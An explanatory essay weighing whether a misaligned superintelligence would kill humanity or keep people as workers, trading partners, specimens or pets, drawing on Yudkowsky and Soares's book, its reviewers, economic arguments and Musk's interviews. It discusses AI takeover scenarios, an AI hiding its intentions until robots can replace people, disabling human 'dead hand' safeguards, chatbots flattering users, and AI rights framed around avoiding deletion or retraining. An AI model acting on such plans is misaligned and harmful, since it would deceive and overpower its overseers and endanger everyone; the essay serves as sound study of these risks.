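# Would a misaligned superintelligence keep humans alive as tools, trading partners, study subjects or pets?

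## Why would a superintelligence that is indifferent to people kill them?

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers, or people generally, would want. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Researchers disagree about what would happen to people after a takeover. Everyone might die, or people might survive but permanently lose control over their future, which is called disempowerment.

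The best-known argument that everyone would die comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that a superintelligence would be misaligned and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. Chapter five, "Its Favorite Things", argues that losing would be fatal. Many people have thought humans might survive because they can work and trade, are interesting, or might make good pets, or because sparing them would take almost no resources. The question of survival assumes both misalignment and takeover, which are disputed separately.

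### Earlier versions of the question

Writers on robotics and AI asked what superior machines would do with people well before modern AI existed. In *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to make human work obsolete by around 2050. He thought voters would tax the robot companies and pay themselves a pension, lowering the retirement age until it approached birth. He expected people to stay in charge because engineers would build something like corporate law into each company's controlling software, and law-abiding companies would jointly suppress any that went rogue.

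That protection does not extend to space. Moravec imagined that companies whose parent firms had failed, and humans who had turned themselves into machines, would redesign themselves there without answering to voters. Neighbours would probably eat any entity that failed to keep up and use its materials and energy for their own goals. He thought this might routinely happen to humans "who dally too long on slow Earth". He expected many of these beings to behave decently, since a long-lived creature benefits from a reputation for honesty, but a good reputation mostly protects those with whom others want to do business.

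In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) started from the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge considered physical extinction possible, but perhaps not the scariest possibility, and wrote, "Think of the different ways we relate to animals." This comparison leaves many outcomes open, since people farm some animals, keep others as pets, experiment on some, protect a few and build over the homes of many more.

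Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains in Japan and later in Belgium and China, wrote in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) about "artilects", or artificial intellects, that would experiment on their own design and keep the changes that worked. Over time their "moral circuits" might change until they felt no sympathy for people. If materials then ran short, they might decide to remove the inferior species that consumed the most. De Garis pointed out that humans kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms.

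De Garis later imagined a political movement against building artilects, the "Terrans". In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), the Terrans fear that artilects will find humanity so inferior, and such a pest, that they exterminate it. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, the Terrans also have a best case, in which the artilects leave the planet and ignore "puny humans". De Garis's own sympathies were divided, and the 2001 essay describes human extinction as a lesser tragedy than artilects never being born.

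### The argument of chapter five

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the machines to be hostile to people or even to have a low opinion of them, although calling humans pests suggests hostility. The argument has four steps.

The argument starts from the premise that AIs end up with goals nobody chose. Developers train a modern AI by automatically and repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but their descendants inherited a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for calories as such. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to earn human approval might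 similarly come to want something that accompanied approval during training, and might later find a purer source of it that involves no satisfied humans.

The second step is that a capable AI pursues its goals persistently. "Wanting" something here means reliably steering toward it, whether or not the AI feels anything. For example, OpenAI's o1 model was told to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so the model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task.

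Third, a superintelligence in control of the world can arrange matter and energy in a vast number of ways, and it will pick the ones that serve its goals best. Few of the possible arrangements contain flourishing people, who need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures, crops, space and a good deal of freedom. If the AI's goals make no reference to people, the best arrangement would supply all of that only by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a future in which people thrive is "not the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes" (quoted in Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk).

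The AI will therefore not create such a future, and it has no reason of its own to preserve the people who already exist.

The argument holds even if humans would be of some use to an AI, provided that the AI could get more of what it wants by spending the same land, energy and material on something else. If an AI had many strange goals, humans would have many chances to be the best means to one of them, but the authors think they almost never would be. The book's official website, in *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists two relatively central points: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. The argument needs both points, because an AI that cared about people slightly, for their own sake, might keep some of them alive however inefficient they were.

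In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares open a chapter with a parable about bird-like aliens who care intensely about how many stones lie in their nests. The right numbers are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), though the aliens do not think of them mathematically. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a correct number feels right to them in the way that "2 + 2 = 4" feels right to a human. Human builders have nothing against primes, but they choose bricks for strength, cost and looks, without considering whether the total is prime. Some houses have a prime number of bricks by luck (around ten thousand, about one number in nine is prime), but a whole city of such houses will not exist unless somebody wants it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to relate to human happiness as human builders relate to primes.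 They compare this prediction to betting that a particular lottery ticket will lose.

The lottery comparison drew an objection on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place. One commenter in the *IABIED misc discussion thread* (the initials stand for the book's title) calls it a counting argument: far more possible goals leave out happy people than include them, so the AI's goals will leave them out. The commenter points out that this shows only that the target is small. Small targets are easier to miss, but we need further reasons to conclude that people who aim at one will miss it. Another participant adds that treating all possible minds as equally likely is only one way to assign probabilities to them, and not a very realistic one.

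This objection seems right as a reply to the claim that AI will be misaligned, and that claim does need the separate argument about training. If we grant misalignment, the objection loses most of its force, but not all of it. A misaligned AI could have goals with no connection to people, or mostly alien goals that include some small concern for humans. The number of conceivable goals of each kind is very little evidence about which kind training tends to produce.

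Yudkowsky's own view of what training produces is more specific than the lottery comparison suggests. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a LessWrong essay by Max Harms of MIRI, quotes him from a recent conversation. He expects an AI to get some parts of its goal "sorta right" in the situations that training covers, while the maximum of that goal, outside those situations, is very different from what its makers hoped for. On this view, the goal may well have had something to do with people at first, but a very powerful system pushes it to a harmful extreme. In a small-scale example from AI Frontiers' summary, an AI that wants humans to express happiness might find that drugging them works best.

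### From indifference to death

The parable explains why an indifferent AI would not go out of its way to make people flourish, but not why it would kill them. Human builders don't care whether a house has a prime number of bricks, yet they don't go around removing a brick from each house that does. An indifferent AI would kill people only if something about their being alive conflicted with what it was doing. There are three main candidates for this conflict, and some depend more than others on the AI's circumstances.

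The AI may want the resources people need to stay alive, such as sunlight, land, water and the planet itself. Collier repeats the old slogan from Yudkowsky's circle, which ends "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak motive, because all living human bodies together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. An AI whose goals have no natural stopping point can always use more resources. A more easily satisfied AI would have less reason to take them, and even an insatiable one might lose very little by leaving people a small share, which is the basis of a separate argument for survival.

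The AI's industry could also kill everyone as a side effect, even if the AI wanted nothing people have and never made a decision about humanity. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Factories and power plants give off heat, alter the air and cover farmland. Human industry does this too, but its owners breathe the same air and eat from the same fields, so at some point they object. Machines that need neither air nor crops would not have that reason to stop.

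AI Frontiers uses orangutans to illustrate death by side effect. Most people bear them no ill will and, other things being equal, would like them to thrive, yet people destroy their forests because they want the land. Since people are after the land, the example also fits the case of taking resources. It shows that harm on this scale requires no malice, but it is less clear evidence for extinction, because orangutans still exist, partly because some humans care enough to protect them. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence would have even that much concern for people.

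The remaining motive is that people might build a rival. A species that has made one superintelligence could make another with different goals, and a second superintelligence is one of the few things that could seriously threaten the first. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a summary of the book that Harms reproduces, says more generally that humanity would compete with the AI for resources and might switch it off. Killing people to prevent a rival would be deliberate. It would make sense even for an AI with modest material needs, because the danger comes mainly from what people can do rather than from their use of resources.

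An AI that feared a rival could, however, dismantle the chip factories and data centres and then keep watch over the survivors, which would disempower humanity without wiping it out. The rival motive gives the AI a reason to kill everyone only if guarding people indefinitely took more resources or carried more risk than killing them. This may be true, but it is an additional assumption, and it seems less plausible the larger the AI's advantage over humans becomes.

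These motives could apply even if there were many AIs. Harms quotes the book as allowing for "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences", and the book's website describes the number as hard to predict. Competition among many AIs could make things worse for people, because an AI that set aside resources for them might fall behind those that didn't. In Moravec's scenario, machines living in space eat the slow for a similar reason.

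### The five hopes and the reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have ended the chapter after the parable, but that long experience has taught them how hard people find the conclusion to accept. So they go on to answer a series of hopes. Collier counts five:

- Humans might be useful to the AI.
- Humans might be trading partners for it.
- Another variant of humans might be useful to it.
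- Humans might make good pets.
- The AI might not care enough to kill anyone.

The authors reply specifically to each of these five hopes. Their replies concern labour and trade, keeping and altering humans, and what a superintelligence would give up by leaving them alone. The book's title is true only if all five hopes fail, because any one that held up could be enough for some people to survive.

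Some of the replies strike Collier as good and others leave her "less convinced", but she does not say which are which. She objects that all of them could have been made in 2008, and in fact were. She therefore calls the book "a regression" that fails to make its case for a world that knows far more about AI.

Earlier in her review, in a passage that isn't about chapter five, Collier points out that the most capable current AIs learn from human writing, which encodes human values and ways of thinking. When these systems have acted against people's interests, she argues, their motives have not been especially alien. Chatbots flatter their users because flattery increases engagement, which makes money. Even Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, reminded her of a jealous ex-girlfriend. If learning from human writing leaves an AI with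 some trace of human concern, the book's claim that it would not care even slightly would be weaker, though Collier does not draw that conclusion herself. She does note that AI safety advocates broadly agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, and that extinction is more controversial.

Harms wrote the most detailed reply to her, but it does not address the five hopes. Harms doubts that anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, or that it makes sense to describe Sydney as having human motives. Harms cheerfully agrees that the argument has stayed the same while the technology changed, and says it had no reason to change because the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on any particular architecture.

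Harms's answer works for half of the chapter. The claim that humans are rarely the most efficient means to an arbitrary end does not depend on how an AI is trained, so if it was sound in 2008 it is sound now. But the chapter also claims that an AI will not care about people at all, which is a prediction about what a particular kind of training produces. In 2008 nobody could train a large language model on a sizeable share of everything humans have written and look at the result. That evidence may turn out to favour Yudkowsky and Soares, since behaviour that looks human need not come from human motives, but it is relevant and Collier is right to want it discussed.

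Most of the exchange between Harms and Collier was about whether the book depends on "FOOM", a runaway process in which an AI rapidly improves its own intelligence. Harms said it does not, since the AI in the book's fictional takeover cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Collier conceded in the comments that her wording about FOOM had been inaccurate. She still held that the book's argument depends on a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, because otherwise people could learn from the earlier ones. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because steps such as engineering a pathogen may require slow physical experiments that intelligence cannot replace.

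Collier's underlying objection was to the book's certainty. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she rejects the claim that it definitely would. One participant in the thread agreed that the book does not establish certainty, but attributed the doubt to how hard it is to know how good alignment science will be when someone first builds a superintelligence. The participant wrote that it "might be an easy call" that a godlike, misaligned one would squash people. The five hopes are reasons to think that this second prediction is harder to make than it seems.

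## Would it need human workers or gain by trading with humans?

A new superintelligence would probably need people at first. People make the chips it would run on, mine the metals, operate the power stations and replace the parts that break. If everyone died on the day it took over, its data centres would soon fail. So even an AI with no concern for humans would have a good reason to keep many of them alive and working.

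An AI would need human workers only until robots could do the same work. If it planned ahead, it would have people build the robots, and it could hide its intentions until they were ready, for example by paying good wages. It also wouldn't need all eight billion people, since only some keep the computers running or support those who do. Being needed therefore gives people more time. It also gives them some bargaining power, but only if they notice what is happening in time and act together.

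Nobody knows how long the delay would be. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that humans are still far better than machines at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry. They don't expect this advantage to last very long, given the investment in drones and self-driving cars. But they add that some of the training data may be hard to get, and that human hands may stay better at some delicate work.

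They also cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers, who put the chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The survey dates from 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, so those dates may well be too late. But the forecast is for when such machines will be possible, and building enough of them would take longer. A superintelligence could shorten both stages by doing the engineering itself. My best guess from this evidence is that replacing human workers would take years or a few decades, rather than centuries.

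### Comparative advantage

Some people think humans would stay useful even after machines had surpassed them at everything, because humans would still have a comparative advantage in some work. Someone has a comparative advantage in making something if their opportunity cost (what they give up to make it) is lower than someone else's, even if they are worse at making everything. The economist David Ricardo used this idea two centuries ago to explain why countries trade.

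Suppose that an AI and a human can each spend the day making either of two goods, A and B:

| | Output if making only A | Output if making only B | Opportunity cost of one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 A | 50 B | 2 A |
| Human | 1 A | 2 B | half an A |

The AI is better at making both goods, but it gives up more A for each B than the human does. Both gain if they trade at 1 A per B. The human makes 2 B and trades them for 2 A, instead of making 1 A directly. The AI gets those 2 B for 2 A. Making them itself would have meant giving up 4 A, so it saves 2 A.

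Gains like these are available however productive the AI becomes, as long as its opportunity costs differ from the human's. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade generally becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable. That is true if the AI improves only at the task where it has a comparative advantage. If it could make 10,000 A or 50 B, it would give up 200 A for each B it made, so human help would be worth a lot. If it improves equally at both tasks, the human's 2 B still save it only 2 A, which is a shrinking share of its output.

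Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading, but an AI that controls the world can also take what people have. Suppose the land and energy that support the human could instead run machines that make 10 A a day. If the AI took that land and energy, it would gain 10 A a day and lose the 2 A it was saving through trade, a net gain of 8 A. Taking them is better for the AI than trading unless it would lose more than 8 A a day to conflict.

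Most of the losses from a conflict happen once, while the gains continue. An AI that lost 8,000 A in a war would recover them in 1,000 days. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on LessWrong, also concludes that the longer the future an AI expects, the lower the chance of success at which it would still rebel. Comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people if something else already protects them, but it doesn't make them any safer.

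Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who took the inhabitants' land instead of simply trading with them. He points out that the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Another LessWrong essay, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, adds that a superintelligence could force people to work without pay. In the example, this would save the AI 4 A a day, which is still less than the machines would make.

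People could lose out even if nobody used force. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the theorem shows who should do which task to maximise output, but does not guarantee that wages will cover what people need. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly notes that the theorem does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. In the example, the human earns 2 A a day, but the owner of the machines would pay up to 10 A a day for the land and energy that keep the human alive, so a human who had to rent them could not afford to live.

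### Horses and ants

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of horses after the arrival of the car. Horses could still pull ploughs and carts, and presumably still had a comparative advantage at some tasks. But most horses' work no longer covered the cost of their feed and stabling. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

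*AGI will not make labor worthless*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humans are unlikely to share this fate because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise in different work, and because they will control the wealth that AI creates. The claim about wealth assumes that there has been no takeover. The claim about substitution is a fair description of current AI, but it becomes weaker once a superintelligence has good robots, because it would then have a cheaper substitute for humans in all but a few tasks.

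Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that ants would be worth trading with if people could make deals with them. Grace is answering another animal comparison, in which the lack of trade with ants is supposed to show that the strong have no reason to bargain with the weak. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects and find leaks. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day, and that for around $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, probably for less than a human cleaner would charge. People can't make this deal because ants can't understand the offer and perhaps can't remember a promise, whereas AIs and humans will be able to talk to each other.

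Grace is right that weakness alone doesn't rule out trade. But her ants are worth hiring only because people have nothing cheaper that does the job. If a swarm of tiny robots could clean the cafeteria for $1 a day, people would not pay the ants $5, however well the ants could talk. People communicate with dogs and horses too, but mostly own and breed them rather than trade with them.

Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that people will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She doubts that this has to happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, so she thinks people may have niche uses for a while. That would extend the period in which humans are useful as tools, but not indefinitely.

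Grace also mentions moving out of the way, a service that needs no skill. If ants would leave a kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey, both sides would gain, because killing ants takes effort. People could likewise offer not to resist an AI. That offer would be worth at most the trouble their resistance would cause the AI.

### Could contracts make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein model that conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Current law makes the dilemma worse by letting AI companies delete or retrain their AIs at will, which leaves a misaligned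 AI with little to lose.

A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would remain to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine, and courts could enforce each one. In their model, each deal earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 deals each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Even then, peace requires some trust, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking first.

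The result assumes that the attacker wins a fixed prize. Salib and Goldstein describe the prize as a share of the limited value that exists today, but land and power stations keep producing. The winner of a war would collect their output every day, just as a trader collects the gains from trade. With the earlier numbers, war yields 10 A a day and trade yields 2 A, so trade never catches up. Impatience would also be a problem for the result. If the AI valued each deal even 0.1% less than the one before, the endless series would be worth only 3,000 points to it.

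Their best reply is that human labour may not use up whatever the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers. If it is short of energy, they agree it would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But if it is short of chips, people are not competing with it, because nobody needs chips to survive. It could hire humans to look after its servers, pay them in things it can spare, and save its computing time for finding primes. This could work for a while, but in the long run the AI would also have a reason to build more chip factories, which need land, energy and materials.

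How much a war would destroy also matters. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both should prefer a deal that gives them more. But if an AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting. People could then bargain for at most about 2%, and they would have no way to make the AI keep its word afterwards. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might make a takeover less rewarding by building a "dead hand" system that would destroy valuable resources afterwards. A superintelligence would presumably try to disable it first.

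They intend their proposal for AIs of "moderate power", which would face risks in a war and which they think could include some superintelligent AIs. They accept that granting rights to an AI would make no difference if it could reliably overpower humanity: "We are dead either way." After a takeover, the AI would also have already suffered most of the losses from fighting. Their proposal is therefore mainly a way to prevent a takeover, and offers much less hope of surviving one.

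### Would AIs need a law that protects humans?

People might not have to be useful if they owned property, which horses never did. In the worked example, a human who owned the land and energy could rent them to the AI for nearly 10 A a day and live well without working, as long as food was still for sale at an affordable price.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares the prospect of living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't need the locals to want their skills or share their values, but they do need them to respect property. Hanson thinks that if robots applied the same law to humans as to each other, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" even when robots were vastly more capable.

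*The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) explains why AIs might keep such a law. If AIs own property and some of them rob humans, every AI has to wonder whether it will be next. Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take that wealth, and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, this argument would still work if human labour were worthless.

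In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could coordinate with each other without including humans. They also think a single AI could plausibly get far enough ahead to control the whole world. Several AIs might merge their minds, or build one successor that represented all their goals.

Hanson's and Assadi's argument fails if one AI dominates, because a sole ruler has no other powerful agents to reassure. Assadi accepts this, but he gives only a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without more chips. Such an explosion is the usual explanation for how one AI would get so far ahead, but a single AI could also come to dominate after a slower contest or through a merger.

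Many AIs of similar strength would probably need some kind of law. Assadi points out that even perfectly rational agents hide information from each other and struggle to commit themselves to keeping promises. AIs might not be able to check each other's intentions by reading each other's code, because neural networks are hard to interpret. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it.

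This is a good argument that AIs would need law among themselves, but it doesn't follow that the law would cover people. "Protect the property of AIs" is a simple rule, and every AI would know that it was protected. Robbing one group frightens others mainly when they think they could be treated the same way, as Assadi's own historical cases show. The Bolsheviks wrecked the Russian economy after 1918 by attacking private property in general. When the United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s, Assadi argues, other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars with them became costlier. But white Americans did not stop trusting their own land titles, and many of them were glad to own the Cherokees' land.

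Assadi answers that the line between humans and AIs might not be clear. If AIs of many kinds develop gradually inside human companies, their property will be mixed up with ours, and weaker AIs may fear losing legal protection themselves if humans lose it. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on the beach, but it doesn't rob him. Assadi thinks robbery is more likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society. So the hope that the law will protect humans depends on there being many AIs, on their power growing slowly, and on their staying divided along lines other than AI versus human.

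Even then, the AIs' need for law might fade. A lecture abstract from the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues that law is valuable because of human limitations such as bias, poor memory and difficulty coordinating in large groups, so agents without them have less reason to value it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects AIs to use contracts and courts, but also to write and enforce laws themselves. AIs that made the laws could tax human owners into poverty without openly abolishing property. Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse danger, that human governments might tax AIs this heavily. They point out that countries rarely do this to foreign companies because both sides would lose the benefits of trade. But humans who lived on rent would have much less to withhold, since their land would produce just as much without them.

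## Would it keep humans to study or as pets?

People look after many animals that do no work for them. Zoos breed rare species, scientists watch wild ones, and families feed pet cats. A superintelligence with no use for human labour might likewise keep some people because it found them interesting or enjoyed having them around.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk is the best-known defender of the idea that an AI would spare people because it found them interesting. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, TechCentral reported that it would try to make its AI "maximally curious" rather than program morality into it. Musk said such an AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

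In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes two of Musk's reasons for not giving an AI a moral code. Musk argues that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and that an AI trained to be good might flip into the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that AIs flip in this way, and adds that if they do, a curious AI could flip too and end up preferring moon dust to cities.

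Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. Killing everyone would free enough material for only "a very small number" of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity". Musk expects robots to make up most of what spreads through the galaxy, so a few more copies of the same robot would add less to the AI's understanding than the only humans in existence.

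This version is better than the 2023 one because it partly answers the efficiency argument in chapter five. Even if humans are not the most interesting thing an AI could make, it could make the more interesting things elsewhere. To keep humans, it would then only have to prefer them to a little more of what it already had plenty of.

The argument assumes that xAI, or someone else, has built curiosity into the AI. Musk told Patel he was not saying the AI "will necessarily adhere to its mission", only that trying was better than not trying. If its makers fail, it might be curious about people by luck, or not at all. Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge even if xAI succeeds. He said it would be "foolish to assume" anyone could control machines with a million times as much intelligence as all living things. Patel suggested that this made him "in some sense" a doomer, whose best hope was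 that an AI would find people interesting. Musk answered that he was trying to be realistic.

In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of his July interview with The Economist, Musk repeats much of this and says that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time. Asked whether he still saw a 10–20% chance of killer robots ending humanity, he said the risk was "not zero" but neither confirmed nor withdrew the figure. He described his philosophy as "Let's enjoy the ride". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* points out that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies build both AI and robots.

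In October Musk spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast The Builders. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), he said that a curious AI would nurture humanity to watch it settle other planets, and would probably leave people alone, much as people do not manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the jungle.

### Humans as a backup

Musk added a different reason in December on Tablet magazine's podcast God Coded. He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans are resilient and well adapted to Earth. He therefore thinks people should remain as a last safeguard for digital intelligence, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* also describes keeping humans as a safeguard in case digital systems prove vulnerable.

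On this view, humans would be useful as insurance. A solar storm or a shared software fault might disable all of the AI's machines at once, and surviving people could in principle repair them. That could make humans worth keeping alive even if such a disaster is very unlikely.

But a superintelligence could protect itself in other ways, such as keeping spare copies of itself switched off deep underground or building machines with several unrelated designs. Musk recommended in the same interview that people store copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, and an AI could store copies of itself there too. People might also refuse to repair an AI that had taken over their world.

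Musk also said on God Coded that people should try to instil values such as freedom of thought and speech in AI. He spoke well of an old proposal to have AI maximise humanity's freedom of action. An AI with that goal would have a much more direct reason to spare people than a curious AI would. But people would have to choose its values, which Musk wanted to avoid in 2023, and the AI would not be misaligned.

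### Could it make something more interesting?

Patel asked Musk whether humans are "really the most interesting collection of atoms". Musk replied that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel said humans are still less interesting than what an AI could turn them into, and Musk answered that extra robots would be identical copies. Patel said the AI could make "a million different varieties of robots". Patel allowed that it might also keep humans on Earth, then turned to the question of control. Musk discussed control and did not return to the varied robots.

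In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presses the point Musk left unanswered, that an AI that valued variety could make AIs that differed from each other. He also objects that Musk compares humanity only with dull alternatives such as rocks, when an AI that maximises something will compare humanity with everything it could make. Leaving people alone to see what happens is very unlikely to be the most interesting option.

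Musk could answer that the AI would already know a great deal about any robot it had designed, whereas humanity developed without it. According to CMSWire, Musk said at the launch of xAI that people have found no evidence of consciousness beyond Earth, which suggests that it is extremely rare. Earth might then hold the only civilisation within reach that evolved by itself, and a good scientist does not throw away a unique specimen. But a specimen can be preserved without being kept alive, as most of those in museums are.

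### Scans and simulations

Alexander replies to Musk that many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. He also argues that keeping human society intact would be an inefficient way to study it. A curious AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate people in whatever situations interested it. He predicts that it would scan everyone, recording each person in enough detail to study or simulate them without the original, and then vaporise the originals as "unnecessary and inconvenient".

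If this is possible, the AI could kill people without losing the information that Musk wants it to keep. The records might also weigh very little. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. At ten bytes per synapse, a record of all eight billion people would take about 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. DNA can in theory store about 4.5 × 10²⁰ bytes per gram, so the record would weigh less than 20 kilograms. Nobody knows whether ten bytes per synapse would be enough, but even a record a thousand times larger would weigh less than 20 tonnes.

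Musk's better point is about the future, since a scan taken today does not show what people will do in a thousand years. A simulation might show that, and the AI could run it many times, changing one thing in each run to see what difference it made. On the real Earth, it could observe only one history, at the speed people live.

It might be hard to simulate eight billion people and their surroundings accurately. If the AI wanted to know exactly what this particular humanity would do, observing the real one might even be the most efficient way to find out. But a scientist usually wants general principles, and rough models are often good enough to find those. Alexander compares these models to the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who have only a few preferences about traffic. Curiosity therefore gives an AI a fairly good reason to keep people alive until it can scan them, and a much weaker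 one afterwards. Musk did not mention scans when he told Patel that the information would be lost.

The AI might also lose interest. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. Musk would presumably reply that humanity keeps changing, so there is always more to learn. That may be true for a long time by human standards, but Alexander thinks that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more appealing.

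Mowshowitz adds that wanting to understand humanity is different from wanting it to be interesting. If an AI only wants to know how humanity will develop, it can find the answer most easily if humanity doesn't develop any further.

### The wrong kind of curiosity

These objections apply even if developers can make an AI curious in the way they intend. Alexander doubts that they can. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity, with one of these goals:

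- It wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, so it eventually empties the solar system, which makes the task trivial.
- It is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet, so it forbids people to have children, who would only complicate matters.
- It is curious about whatever is most complex by some mathematical definition. Random noise is more complex than people by many such definitions, so it replaces them with noise.

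He himself says the last case is exaggerated. Still, a superintelligence with any of these goals would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and Musk's argument gives no reason to think people would be safe from it.

Musk expects truth-seeking to keep an AI sane, because nobody can discover new physics while believing falsehoods. Patel replied that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so an AI could seek the truth about physics and still have terrible aims. Musk answered that those scientists were trapped in a system they did not necessarily believe in. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain why an AI that was good at physics would care about people. When Patel pressed him on that, Musk went back to saying that humanity is interesting and that "these things are only probabilities".

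An AI might also learn about the world without being curious, as *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues on the book's website. Chess programs win without the dedication that human players need, and a superintelligence could similarly test hypotheses without feeling fascinated. It would still gather information that helped it reach its other goals, so it would have a reason to study people while they were a possible threat or a source of useful knowledge. That reason would disappear once it had learned enough.

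On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that values people as relics of its own history. They think this is unlikely, and add that such an AI might preserve human brains "in amber" or keep a digital file. They "mostly expect" a superintelligence to kill people, but cannot rule out that it would keep records or occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting.

### What happened to the chimpanzees?

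Musk often compares humans with chimpanzees. When Patel pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that humans could exterminate all chimpanzees but have chosen to set up protected zones for them. On God Coded, he said a superintelligence would see wars between countries much as people see fights between groups of chimpanzees, which they watch while taking notes.

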